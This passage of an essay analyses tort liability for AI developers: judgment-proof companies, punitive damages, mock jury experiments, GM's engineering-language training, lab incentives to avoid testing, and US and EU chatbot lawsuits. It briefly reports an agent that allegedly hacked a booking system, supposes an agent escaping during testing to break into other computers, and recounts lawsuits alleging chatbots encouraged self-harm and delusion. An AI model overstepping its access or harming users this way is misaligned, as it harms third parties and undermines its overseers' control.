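Shavell found the judgment-proof problem milder under negligence, because a careful company owes nothing. The $2 billion precaution only halves the company's expected liability under strict liability, but could eliminate it under negligence. If courts reliably found the company careless without the precaution and careful with it, the precaution would save 0.2% of $1.75 trillion, or $3.5 billion, and the company would buy it. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the precaution would save $1.75 billion, and the company would again decline.

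Ramakrishnan uses the same idea to defend negligence as the main rule for AI developers. He gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety regimes. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
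| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society should want the comprehensive regime. Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic regime, which costs it $60 million including expected damages. Under negligence, if a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer picks that one because it can pay $50 million and owe no damages.

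Negligence also gives the developer an incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but the incentive is too weak on Ramakrishnan's own figures, although he calls it significant. If the court would accept nothing less than the comprehensive regime, avoiding fault costs the developer $200 million, compared with $60 million for being careless, so the developer goes back to the basic regime. A demanding standard can therefore produce less safety than a moderate one when the defendant is small compared with the harm.

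Economists also disagree about whether strict liability or negligence produces more care. Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. The abstract of *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports that strict liability produces more care if care costs money. Money matters partly because a company heading for bankruptcy would lose the cash anyway, so spending it on safety is partly free. For a rare catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of ruin, this discount takes only $2 million off the price of the $2 billion precaution, which would not change any of the company's choices above.

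### Multiplying the damages

The standard remedy for a low q is to raise the damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, set out the rule that a court should multiply the harm by one over the chance that the injurer has to pay:

total damages = H × (1/q)

The injurer then expects to pay q × H/q, which is simply H.

The rule works only if the company can pay the multiplied sum. The table shows what the company expects to pay if a catastrophe happens, with q at 50% and W at $1.75 trillion.

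| Harm | Expected payment, ordinary damages | Expected payment, multiplied damages |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $875 billion |
| $5 trillion | $875 billion | $875 billion |

The multiplier closes the whole gap for the $100 billion harm but only part of it for the $1 trillion harm, because the court would award $2 trillion and the company can't pay that much. It does nothing for the $5 trillion harm, since ordinary damages already exceed everything the company has. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists have used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms. The table is a good reason to distinguish the two terms, because a multiplier helps only with defendants who disappear.

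Real punitive damages also probably don't work like the formula. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi, 1998) compared four American states that don't allow punitive damages with the rest of the country. From 1988 to 1992, the four had about 10 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people and the others had about 13.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. If punitive damages deterred carelessness, the four states should have had higher accident rates. Viscusi argues that juries can't apply refined economic rules, and that markets and regulators give companies stronger reasons to be safe. Exxon paid for part of the research. Four states are a small sample, and a company with plants across the country may follow one safety policy everywhere, which would hide any effect. Still, the study doesn't support relying on punitive damages to close the gap,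 even for ordinary accidents.

### Late payments and short careers

In the model so far, the company pays at once. But companies discount later payments, treating a dollar due in the future as worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a saving of $1.75 billion ten years from now is worth about $675 million today.

Society discounts too, but with less effect. At 3 percent, $5 billion in ten years is worth $3.7 billion today, and the precaution is still worth its cost. If the harm comes immediately and only the lawsuits take ten years, society's $5 billion loss isn't discounted. Discounting matters most for harms that build up slowly, such as the moisture damage in Takata's airbag inflators, and less after a sudden public disaster, because investors would sell the company's shares the next morning.

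Managers who decide whether to buy a precaution may have left by the time a catastrophe happens. Trout quotes John Downer, who has written about catastrophic technologies, as saying that organizations handle rare disasters badly because managers hold their posts for only a few years and investors watch quarterly earnings. A manager who skips the $2 billion-a-year precaution for four years has a 99.2% chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time, compared with 99.6% for a manager who buys it every year. Their board will almost certainly see two clean records, and the first manager will have spent $8 billion less, so the board will promote that manager if it promotes people on results.

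### Probabilities without a claims history

This calculation treats 0.2% and 0.1% as known, but a company that has never had a catastrophe has no record from which to estimate them. Ruling out a yearly chance as high as 0.2% with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,500 company-years without a catastrophe. Five companies would need three centuries to accumulate that many, and their products would be very different by then.

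So the company has to rely on judgment, and judgments vary widely. Friedman reports a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI causes an extinction-level event, while a tenth of respondents gave 25 percent or more. An extinction would leave no one to sue, so q, the company's chance of having to pay, would be zero. Small differences in the estimated risk reduction also affect the decision. The precaution is worth buying for society if it lowers the yearly risk by 0.04 percentage points, but the company, even if it were certain to have to pay, needs a reduction of about 0.114 points. Nobody can tell from experience which of those two reductions a precaution achieves.

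Trout adds that people tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to give them far too much weight. Firms in older industries that have already seen disasters tend to manage such risks better, but firms in a new industry lack that experience.

The company could improve its estimates by testing, but liability gives it a reason not to. Ramakrishnan explains that test results can help victims prove causation and can show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Diligent testing is also evidence of reasonable care, so the incentive is mixed. But a company that expects bad results may prefer not to test, and its estimate of Δp will then be a guess by people with an interest in a low number.

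### Gambling for resurrection

A company that is likely to fail anyway has less to lose from a disaster. It may even gain from a risk that a healthy company would refuse, because a lucky outcome would save it and it would probably fail otherwise. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose two companies would each be worth $1.75 trillion if they survived the year and nothing if they didn't. One has a 10% chance of surviving and the other 97%. Each can skip its safety tests and release a product early, which raises its chance of commercial survival by two percentage points but adds a 3% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe that would certainly destroy the company.

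Skipping the tests raises the struggling company's expected value from $175 billion to about $204 billion, so it skips them. Skipping them would lower the secure company's expected value from $1,698 billion to $1,681 billion, so it runs them. The expected harm to society from skipping the tests is $150 billion in both cases, and the companies choose differently only because the struggling company's owners have less of their own money at stake.

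Fear of ruin can also make a company more careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because of accidents or poor profits. If accidents are the greater threat to its survival, it may take even more care than society would want. If poor profits are the greater threat, it takes less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would predict. Studies have found that firms with thin margins have less safe products or more worker injuries. Trout notes that this fits the theory, but that a simpler explanation is that such firms can't afford safety. He expects AI startups that are quickly spending their investors' money to worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster.

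### Benefits the company can't capture

The gaps so far all make a company too careless. A counterargument is that companies also earn only part of the value they create. Someone who gets a correct diagnosis from a chatbot may gain far more than the subscription costs. If the developer has to pay for every harm but earns only part of the benefit, it may withhold things that people would be better off having. Ramakrishnan's example is information about the safe dose of a common medicine, which some users could use to harm themselves. A developer liable for each such case would make its model refuse far too often. He thinks liability has probably driven valuable vaccines off the market in the same way.

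This changes the example if the precaution is a delay. Suppose the company loses the $2 billion by releasing a product later. Customers and others also lose by waiting. If their losses exceed $3 billion, the delay costs society more than the $5 billion it gains, and the company is right to refuse it, though for the wrong reason. If the precaution is better security against theft, customers lose nothing and the original result stands.

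One reply is that an activity should stop if its profits can't cover the damage it does, as an English judge said of dangerous machines in 1880. Shavell proposes another, which is to make companies pay for all the harm they cause and subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because even a heavily subsidized developer would save money each time its model refused a risky but useful request. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and it is hard to imagine a government running such a scheme well.

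His objection is strongest for ordinary harms, where the company would pay for all the harm it causes. In the catastrophe example, it bears only 17.5% of the harm. The company will still be too willing to release a product that carries this risk if it captures more than 17.5% of the product's benefits, and too cautious if it captures less. The share of benefits a company captures is hard to estimate for any general-purpose technology.

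Companies also spend too little on safety research because they don't capture all of its benefits. Friedman points out that rivals can easily copy a tool for controlling AI systems once someone releases it. If four similar companies copied the $2 billion precaution and each cut its own risk by the same amount, society would gain $25 billion, but the company that paid for the precaution would save no more than before.

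### Isn't ruin enough of a deterrent?

A natural objection is that no sane company wants to destroy itself, whatever its expected liability. Ramakrishnan cites several studies that found that reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they have to pay, and customers can leave without proving causation in court.

Reputation does help, because it raises q. A company that would escape half of all lawsuits might still lose its business every time. In the example, that doubles the precaution's value to the company, from $875 million to $1.75 billion, so a precaution costing $1.5 billion would now look worthwhile. The $2 billion one still would not, because the company can lose no more than its whole worth of $1.75 trillion. That figure already includes the profits its owners expect in future, so losing in court after losing all its customers would not add to the loss.

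Some of the damage to reputation would also fall on the company's rivals. Trout compares a major AI accident to Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident, and expects it to hurt the whole industry. Each company has reason to fear that, but in its own calculation it ignores the harm its accident would do to its rivals.

The more serious weakness of the model is its assumption that companies care only about money. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and guesses that they wouldn't. That is only an intuition, but a reasonable one. Executives would have to live through the catastrophe too, so they might buy a precaution that expected liability alone wouldn't justify. But if they believe the future depends on their company building advanced AI first, they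 might skip a precaution even when expected liability would justify it.

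## Do juries punish companies for writing the calculation down?

A company that compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent usually leaves a written record. If the company then rejects the measure, a jury may later read that record, so doing the calculation creates a legal risk. In the main experiment on this question, mock jurors gave larger awards against a company that had done the calculation, but most wanted to punish the company whether or not it had.

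The first hints that juries do this came from real verdicts. Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) describes the case of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who died in 1994 after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had estimated that a new latch part would cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later threw out. After the $4.8 billion Malibu verdict against GM, according to Viscusi, one juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." But nobody can tell from a verdict what the jurors would have done without the documents. The McGee jury also saw Ivey's memo and refused to award punitive damages.

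### Seven versions of one defect

Viscusi gave 489 jury-eligible adults a story about a carmaker whose cars had a faulty electrical system that caused ten burn deaths a year. In most versions, a safer design would have cost $400 per car, or $40 million in total, which is $4 million per death prevented. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. Each person read one version and standard jury instructions, then said whether the company should also pay punitive damages, and how much.

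In the simplest version, the company did no analysis. It thought there might be some risk but did not expect it to be significant, and pointed out that the car had one of the best safety records in its class. In other versions, the company compared costs with benefits and rejected the safer design as too expensive. Depending on the version, it priced a death at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded, or $3 million, the figure NHTSA then used.

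A 2002 follow-up study with 206 people added two versions. In one, a staff engineer did the analysis and the company never used it, which is what GM said about Ivey's memo. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led it to reinforce doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money.

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
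|---|---|---|
| No analysis; safer design costs $1 million per death prevented | 92% | $1 million |
| No analysis; safer design costs $4 million per death prevented | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per death | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per death | No fewer | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with its purpose explained (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

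(In a seventh version, the company overestimated what the safer design would cost. The mock jurors did not punish it more for the mistake.)

A sound analysis did not protect the company. At NHTSA's own price, preventing ten deaths was worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost, so under the Hand formula the company was not even negligent. The mock jurors were still no less likely to punish it, and their median award was ten times as high as when it had done no analysis. (At today's $14.2 million per death, the safer design would be worth $142 million, and the same company would have a much weaker excuse.)

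The company also did worse when it valued lives more highly. Viscusi suggests that its figure worked as an anchor, a number that pulls people's estimates towards it. Jurors who wanted to give the company a stronger reason to be safe had to go above its own figure. Anchors can change how much jurors award. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson 2003), a review of the book that reprints the car experiment, describes another experiment involving an environmental accident. The median award was $15 million when the victims' lawyer asked for $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer asked for $50 million to $150 million. In a real trial, jurors would also hear the lawyer's request, so the memo's figure might matter less than it did in the car experiment.

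Both results look weaker when measured by Feigenson's geometric means, a kind of average that limits the pull of a few enormous awards. By that measure, awards against the company that did an analysis were about one and a half times as high, not ten times, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The higher value of life raised the geometric mean by only 20 percent, though it nearly tripled the median. The abstract of Viscusi's working paper said that analyses made punitive awards more frequent, but the published abstract says only that analyses did not make such awards less likely. It seems safe to conclude that the analysis didn't help the company, and it probably hurt. Explaining the analysis may have helped, but with only about a hundred people reading each version, the drop from 85 to 76 percent could easily be chance.

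Even so, the medians imply a perverse incentive to avoid the analysis. Suppose all ten families sue and each jury adds the median punitive award to $800,000 in compensation. A company that did no analysis would owe $18 million, much less than the $40 million cost of the safer design. One that valued each death at $800,000 would owe $43 million, and one that used NHTSA's figure would owe $108 million. A company that had done either analysis would save money by fixing the defect, but it would have spent least by skipping the analysis and leaving the defect in place.

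### Would instructions or judges help?

Without instructions, mock jurors don't follow the economists' rule that punitive damages should rise as the chance of detecting misconduct falls. In one experiment that Feigenson describes, awards did not rise when detection was less likely. Viscusi then gave mock jurors model instructions designed to produce efficient awards, and reported in 2002 that the jurors were unwilling or unable to follow them.

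*Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi 2000) compared almost 500 potential jurors with a sample of state judges and found that the judges did somewhat better. They made fewer mistakes about the size of risks and were less prone to a "zero-risk mentality", the view that no amount is too much to spend on safety. The jurors' errors were especially large when an accident was very unlikely but would be very destructive.

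In one of these cases, an airline had declined to repair a defect because the repair would cost more than the accidents it was expected to prevent. About 84 percent of the mock jurors wanted punitive damages. Feigenson notes that judges also tended to favour punitive damages when the chance of a crash was as low as one in a million but the crash would kill dozens or hundreds of people. He doubts that this was simply an error, since people may reasonably think a company should overspend by $500 on a cargo door when so many lives are at stake. If real courts reason this way, a company that recorded a tiny chance of catastrophe and decided not to pay to prevent it would get little protection from punitive damages by showing that the chance was small.

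### Were the mock jurors wrong?

Viscusi argues that hindsight is to blame, because once somebody has died, jurors compare a small expense with an identifiable death and forget how unlikely the death was. *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun's reply to the car experiment, accepts the findings for the sake of argument but questions this explanation. Hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Every mock juror in the experiment knew about the deaths, so hindsight can't easily explain why jurors awarded more in some versions than in others.

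MacCoun suggested that the cause might instead be a clash of values between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice. Jurors could reasonably object that the carmaker in the story weighed its own costs against the lives of customers who had not agreed to the trade, whereas someone who declines to pay thousands more for a slightly safer car is weighing their own money against their own safety. Feigenson adds that people usually blame someone who causes harm knowingly more than someone who causes it by accident. A company that predicts ten deaths and goes ahead knows that people will die, even if it doesn't know who. Some mock jurors may also have thought of the Pinto when they read about a car company, burn deaths and a cost-benefit analysis.

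These arguments justify anger at the decision better than they justify the difference between the awards. The company that did no analysis sold the same car with the same defect. It suspected a risk but did not try to measure it. If jurors punish it less, they reward it for not finding out how large the risk was. Feigenson, who defends juries on many other points, also found this result hard to justify.

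Another criticism is that people filling in a questionnaire alone are not a jury. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, raised it against a related study by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie, in which mock jurors considered a railway that wanted to run trains carrying toxic herbicides on a hazardous stretch of track. A third of those who knew of no accident would have kept the trains off the track, while two thirds of those who knew that an accident had happened wanted punitive damages. Lempert argued that discussion and a warning from the judge might reduce such biases. He also objected that punitive damages exist mainly to punish immoral conduct, so a jury that manages risk badly isn't necessarily failing at its job. Viscusi and Hastie (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, called his account of their research "confusing and incorrect".

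Deliberation seems to increase the size of jury awards. Feigenson describes an experiment with more than 500 six-person mock juries. Of the juries that awarded money, 83 percent gave more than their median member had wanted beforehand, and 27 percent gave at least as much as their most severe member had wanted. He points out that the increase may be reasonable, because jurors hear good arguments for punishment that they had not thought of. But the experiment gives a company no reason to expect deliberation to cancel the effect Viscusi found.

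Exxon paid for some of this research while appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. It helped fund the railway study, and Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, thank it for supporting their survey of 899 potential jurors. The book that reprints the car experiment acknowledges partial sponsorship by ExxonMobil, though that doesn't establish that the company paid for the experiment itself. Lempert vouched for Hastie's integrity and thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the work because of its sponsor. He worried more about which questions Exxon chose to fund, since even excellent studies can give a distorted picture if they all examine the failings of juries. Exxon cited some of the research in its appeal, and other companies pointed the Supreme Court to many of the studies in *State Farm v. Campbell*.

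### "Be factual, not fantastic"

In the 1970s and 1980s all the big American carmakers wrote detailed analyses of safety costs. Viscusi thinks they learned from their defeats in court, and he argues that GM's later silence about safety was probably a response to how juries had treated such studies.

The best evidence of that silence is a 2008 presentation that trained GM engineers in how to write about possible defects. NHTSA attached it to the May 2014 consent order, in which GM admitted that it had reported the switch defect too late. The presentation discouraged the sentence "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen." According to The Hill's *GM to staff*, the presentation also listed 69 expressions to avoid, including "decapitating" and "inferno". CNN Money (2014) found "Hindenburg", "Titanic" and "You're toast" on the list. The Hill reports that the presentation told engineers, "Be factual,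 not fantastic, in your writing." It instructed them to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and to ask themselves how they would react if a newspaper or television station reported their words.

The presentation gave some good advice, such as writing that windshield wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for several minutes. That helps a mechanic much more than calling the car a deathtrap. But its list of words to avoid also included "safety", "safety related" and "serious", which engineers need to warn each other. It included "defect" because the word "can be regarded as a legal admission" (Design Engineering, *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn't use*). Avoiding "safety related" also makes it easier for the company never to reach the determination that starts its five-day reporting deadline. NHTSA (2014) criticized the training materials for discouraging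 such words and said GM badly needed to rethink its corporate philosophy. GM replied that its culture had changed since 2008 and that it now encouraged employees to discuss safety (Fox Business, *GM to engineers*).

Some GM employees also took no notes at safety meetings, Valukas reported, because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Companies can also discuss a danger through their lawyers, and courts will usually protect the lawyers' confidential notes and advice. A jury is then less likely to read a frank discussion of the danger, though the underlying facts don't become secret. The notes of GM's interview with Ivey, for example, stayed confidential for years.

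None of this shows that fear of juries was the main cause. GM warned in one slide of the 2008 presentation that recalls and NHTSA investigations were making headlines every week, so it was also worried about regulators and the press. Its engineers had classed the ignition switch fault as an inconvenience, which gave them a simpler reason not to put a dollar value on deaths from it.

Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies that analyse risks by the government's methods and use the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. A company could show the jury such an analysis if a safety measure had failed the cost-benefit test, but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it on their own. This would remove much of the reason to avoid doing the calculation. But it would also let the company choose when the jury sees the analysis. The company's own engineers would have estimated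 the number of deaths, which is as easy to get wrong as the value placed on each life.

### Does liability discourage AI developers from looking for danger?

Ramakrishnan makes a broader version of this argument about AI. It covers any evidence of danger, whether or not anyone has priced the harm.

Ramakrishnan argues that companies have reasons not to look for dangers even when nobody can sue them, because bad test results can frighten customers and attract unwelcome attention. The threat of lawsuits adds another reason, since the same results can become evidence for the victims. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods also face regulators who can demand tests and reports, which pushes them to test. Ramakrishnan sees no such regime for AI, so he expects a narrowly self-interested lab to be even more reluctant to test than a carmaker. This slightly overstates the lack of regulation,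 since California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

His next premise is that society depends heavily on the labs to find these dangers. A few companies have most of the expertise and the most advanced models, and some of the worst risks, such as AI systems that evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood. Outside experts can't easily take over this work. Many of the people who test models for dangerous capabilities used to work at the labs, and they need the labs' permission to get access. The Wisconsin trooper who worked out why a Cobalt's airbags had failed needed only the wrecked car and some documents, but an outsider has no comparable way to examine an unreleased model.

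If both premises are right, the threat of lawsuits discourages the people best placed to find dangers from looking for them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse, and that independent parties need legal power to check that developers are investigating properly.

The strength of the effect depends on the liability rule. As an invented example, suppose a model might cause $1 billion of harm, and records from a safety test would raise the victims' chance of proving what caused it from 20 to 60 percent. Under negligence, the victims must also prove that the lab was careless. Suppose their chance of doing so is 80 percent if the lab did not test, 30 percent if it tested and acted on the results, and 95 percent if it tested and ignored them. The table shows what the lab should expect to pay if the harm happens.

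| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $200 million | $160 million |
| Test, and act on the results | $600 million | $180 million |
| Test, and ignore the results | $600 million | $570 million |

Under strict liability, testing adds $400 million to the lab's expected bill, however responsibly it behaves afterwards. Under negligence, testing adds only $20 million if the lab acts on the results but $410 million if it ignores them. A lab that intends to fix what it finds should therefore prefer negligence, while a lab that expects to find something it won't fix has a strong reason not to look under either rule. (The table leaves out the main benefit of testing, which is that a lab may prevent the harm. It also leaves out punitive damages, which would make ignoring the results more expensive under both rules.)

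Frontier labs do investigate and disclose, which is a difficulty for Ramakrishnan's argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish long reports on their own models, including results of tests for dangerous capabilities and accounts of models behaving badly. If fear of lawsuits were the main influence on the labs, they would not publish so much. Ramakrishnan himself says it would be a mistake to treat them as driven entirely by narrow self-interest, though he sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

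The reports are weaker evidence against the claim that labs investigate and disclose less than they otherwise would, because nobody outside a lab can count the tests it decided not to run. Disclosing tests that a model passed can also help a lab in court. When the family of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company answered that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before release and cited its published safety scorecard. A record of a failed test would help the victims' lawyers instead.

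Liability should also discourage some kinds of investigation more than others. A study of whether a chatbot has harmed vulnerable users could give victims the proof they need. A report that a model might help someone make a biological weapon gives nobody grounds to sue until an attack happens. If the damages would then bankrupt the lab anyway, proof that it knew of the danger can't add much to what it pays. Labs could therefore publish frank reports about catastrophic risks while being much more guarded about harms that have already happened.

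The car experiment offers AI labs limited guidance, because it tested reactions to a company that priced lives, not one that looked for hazards and published what it found. In the closest version, the company explained how its analyses had led to other safety improvements, and the median award against it was $1 million, the same as against the company that had done no analysis.

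## What could a frontier lab be made to pay for harm?

Under American law, a frontier lab may have to pay for injuries its carelessness causes, up to everything it owns. So far, no court appears to have ordered a frontier lab to pay for a death. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, the largest known over how a lab built its models, compensated authors and publishers for pirated books. The law is still developing, and new European rules apply from 9 December 2026.

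### Is a chatbot a product?

No federal statute sets liability when an AI system injures someone, so American victims rely mostly on state injury law. They usually claim both negligence and product liability. Product liability can be easier to prove because the main question is whether the product was defective rather than whether the lab was careless. But it applies only if a model counts as a product.

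Courts have long treated dangerous goods differently from dangerous words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But it noted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too. A chatbot conveys ideas, as the encyclopedia did, but it is also software that people use as a tool, much as pilots use charts.

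The best-known ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with artificial characters. Garcia (2025) told the Senate that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and to gain children's trust. Judge Anne Conway let most of her case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

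Other courts are free to disagree with Conway, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal. Conway's line between design and ideas will also be hard to draw when the alleged defect is what the chatbot said. In one such case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

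Victims would do best under strict liability, which wouldn't require them to prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose it on AI makers. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means.

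### The suits over ChatGPT

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Adam Raine, who was 16, had killed himself that April. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

They also allege in their complaint that OpenAI brought the launch of its GPT-4o model forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. Sam Altman, the chief executive, allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. In October 2025 the parents added an allegation that OpenAI had weakened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about self-harm.

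OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its answer that November, the company defended its testing and wrote that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited bypassing safeguards.

Even if the parents prove that OpenAI shortened its tests, to win they would also have to show that proper testing would have exposed the danger and that fixing it would probably have saved their son. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote publicly that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That may help the parents, because longer testing might have caught this weakness.

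The case appears not to have reached trial. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents the Raines alongside a private law firm, has helped bring more than a dozen suits against OpenAI in California. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of them now form a single coordinated proceeding. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

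Other suits concern killings. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him.

Nine states have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued that October mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. A state that proves deception may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, and it can ask for fines. Arizona's consumer fraud law, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted a million misled users as a million violations, the maximum would be $10 billion, though courts usually impose far less.

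### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, a point still disputed in the United States. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so models already on sale mostly stay under the 1985 rules.

Under the new directive, European victims will have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but they won't have to prove carelessness. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is likely true. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract. The old directive let countries cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items at no less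 than €70 million, but the new one has no such provision.

The directive has large gaps, though. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but only individuals can claim, so a company whose factory stopped because of a faulty model would get nothing. A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. Labs could often try this defence, because many of the risks of new models are poorly understood.

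European courts will also have to separate products from advice. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive doesn't treat information as a product either, so courts could face the same dispute over a chatbot's bad medical advice.

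A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove carelessness, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. Claims outside the product directive, including most claims by businesses, therefore depend on each country's own law.

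### What stands between a mass harm and a payment?

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a criminal using a lab's model to write a computer worm. If the worm did $100 billion of damage, the lab might have to pay for very little of it.

The lab would blame the criminal, but American courts don't always accept that defence. If a landlord carelessly leaves a building's front door unlocked and a burglar attacks a tenant, the landlord may be liable, because crime is the risk that a lock guards against. A lab that had tested its model for help with cyberattacks would struggle to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable. An early test may be a suit against xAI by a woman who alleges that its chatbot turned her photographs into sexually explicit images. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she sued only xAI, not the users who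 asked for the images.

Even if the lab is liable, a jury may divide the blame. In many states each defendant pays only its own share of at least some damages, so victims can't collect the share assigned to a criminal who has no money. More companies share the blame when the harm comes from an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class. The maker of the model, the company hosting it, the business that built the agent and the user could all argue about who should pay.

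Most of the worm's damage would probably be lost business, and under American negligence law victims often can't recover purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

To prove carelessness, the victims would need the lab's test results and internal messages. They can demand these in a lawsuit, but generally only if a judge lets the case proceed, and a settlement may keep the documents from the public. The worm's victims also wouldn't have the criminal's conversations, whereas the Raines had their son's and could allege that OpenAI's own system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light, according to the law professor Anat Lior, whom Axios also quotes. Ramakrishnan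 proposes a similar rule for negligence claims, which would let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something that closely resembles an intentional crime.

A lab can use contracts to shift the cost of harm to others. OpenAI's terms of use have capped what it owes a user at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. They have also required business users to cover OpenAI's losses when outsiders sue over the business's use of the service. These terms don't stop outsiders from suing the lab, but the lab may then recover its losses from the business customer, if the customer can afford to pay.

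Some harm could come from models that a lab has never released. Product liability generally covers what a company sells or distributes, and Ramakrishnan lists internal use and the storage of model weights among the gaps in that coverage. If thieves stole a model, or an agent escaped during testing and broke into another company's computers, the victims would have to prove negligence with evidence held almost entirely by the lab. Prosecutors and regulators may be better able to get that evidence. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

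A calculation with invented chances shows how quickly these obstacles add up for the worm.

| Step | Chance or share | What the lab should expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | | $100 billion |
| Victims prove which model the criminal used | 50% | $50 billion |
| The court allows the claim despite the crime | 60% | $30 billion |
| Victims prove that the lab was careless | 50% | $15 billion |
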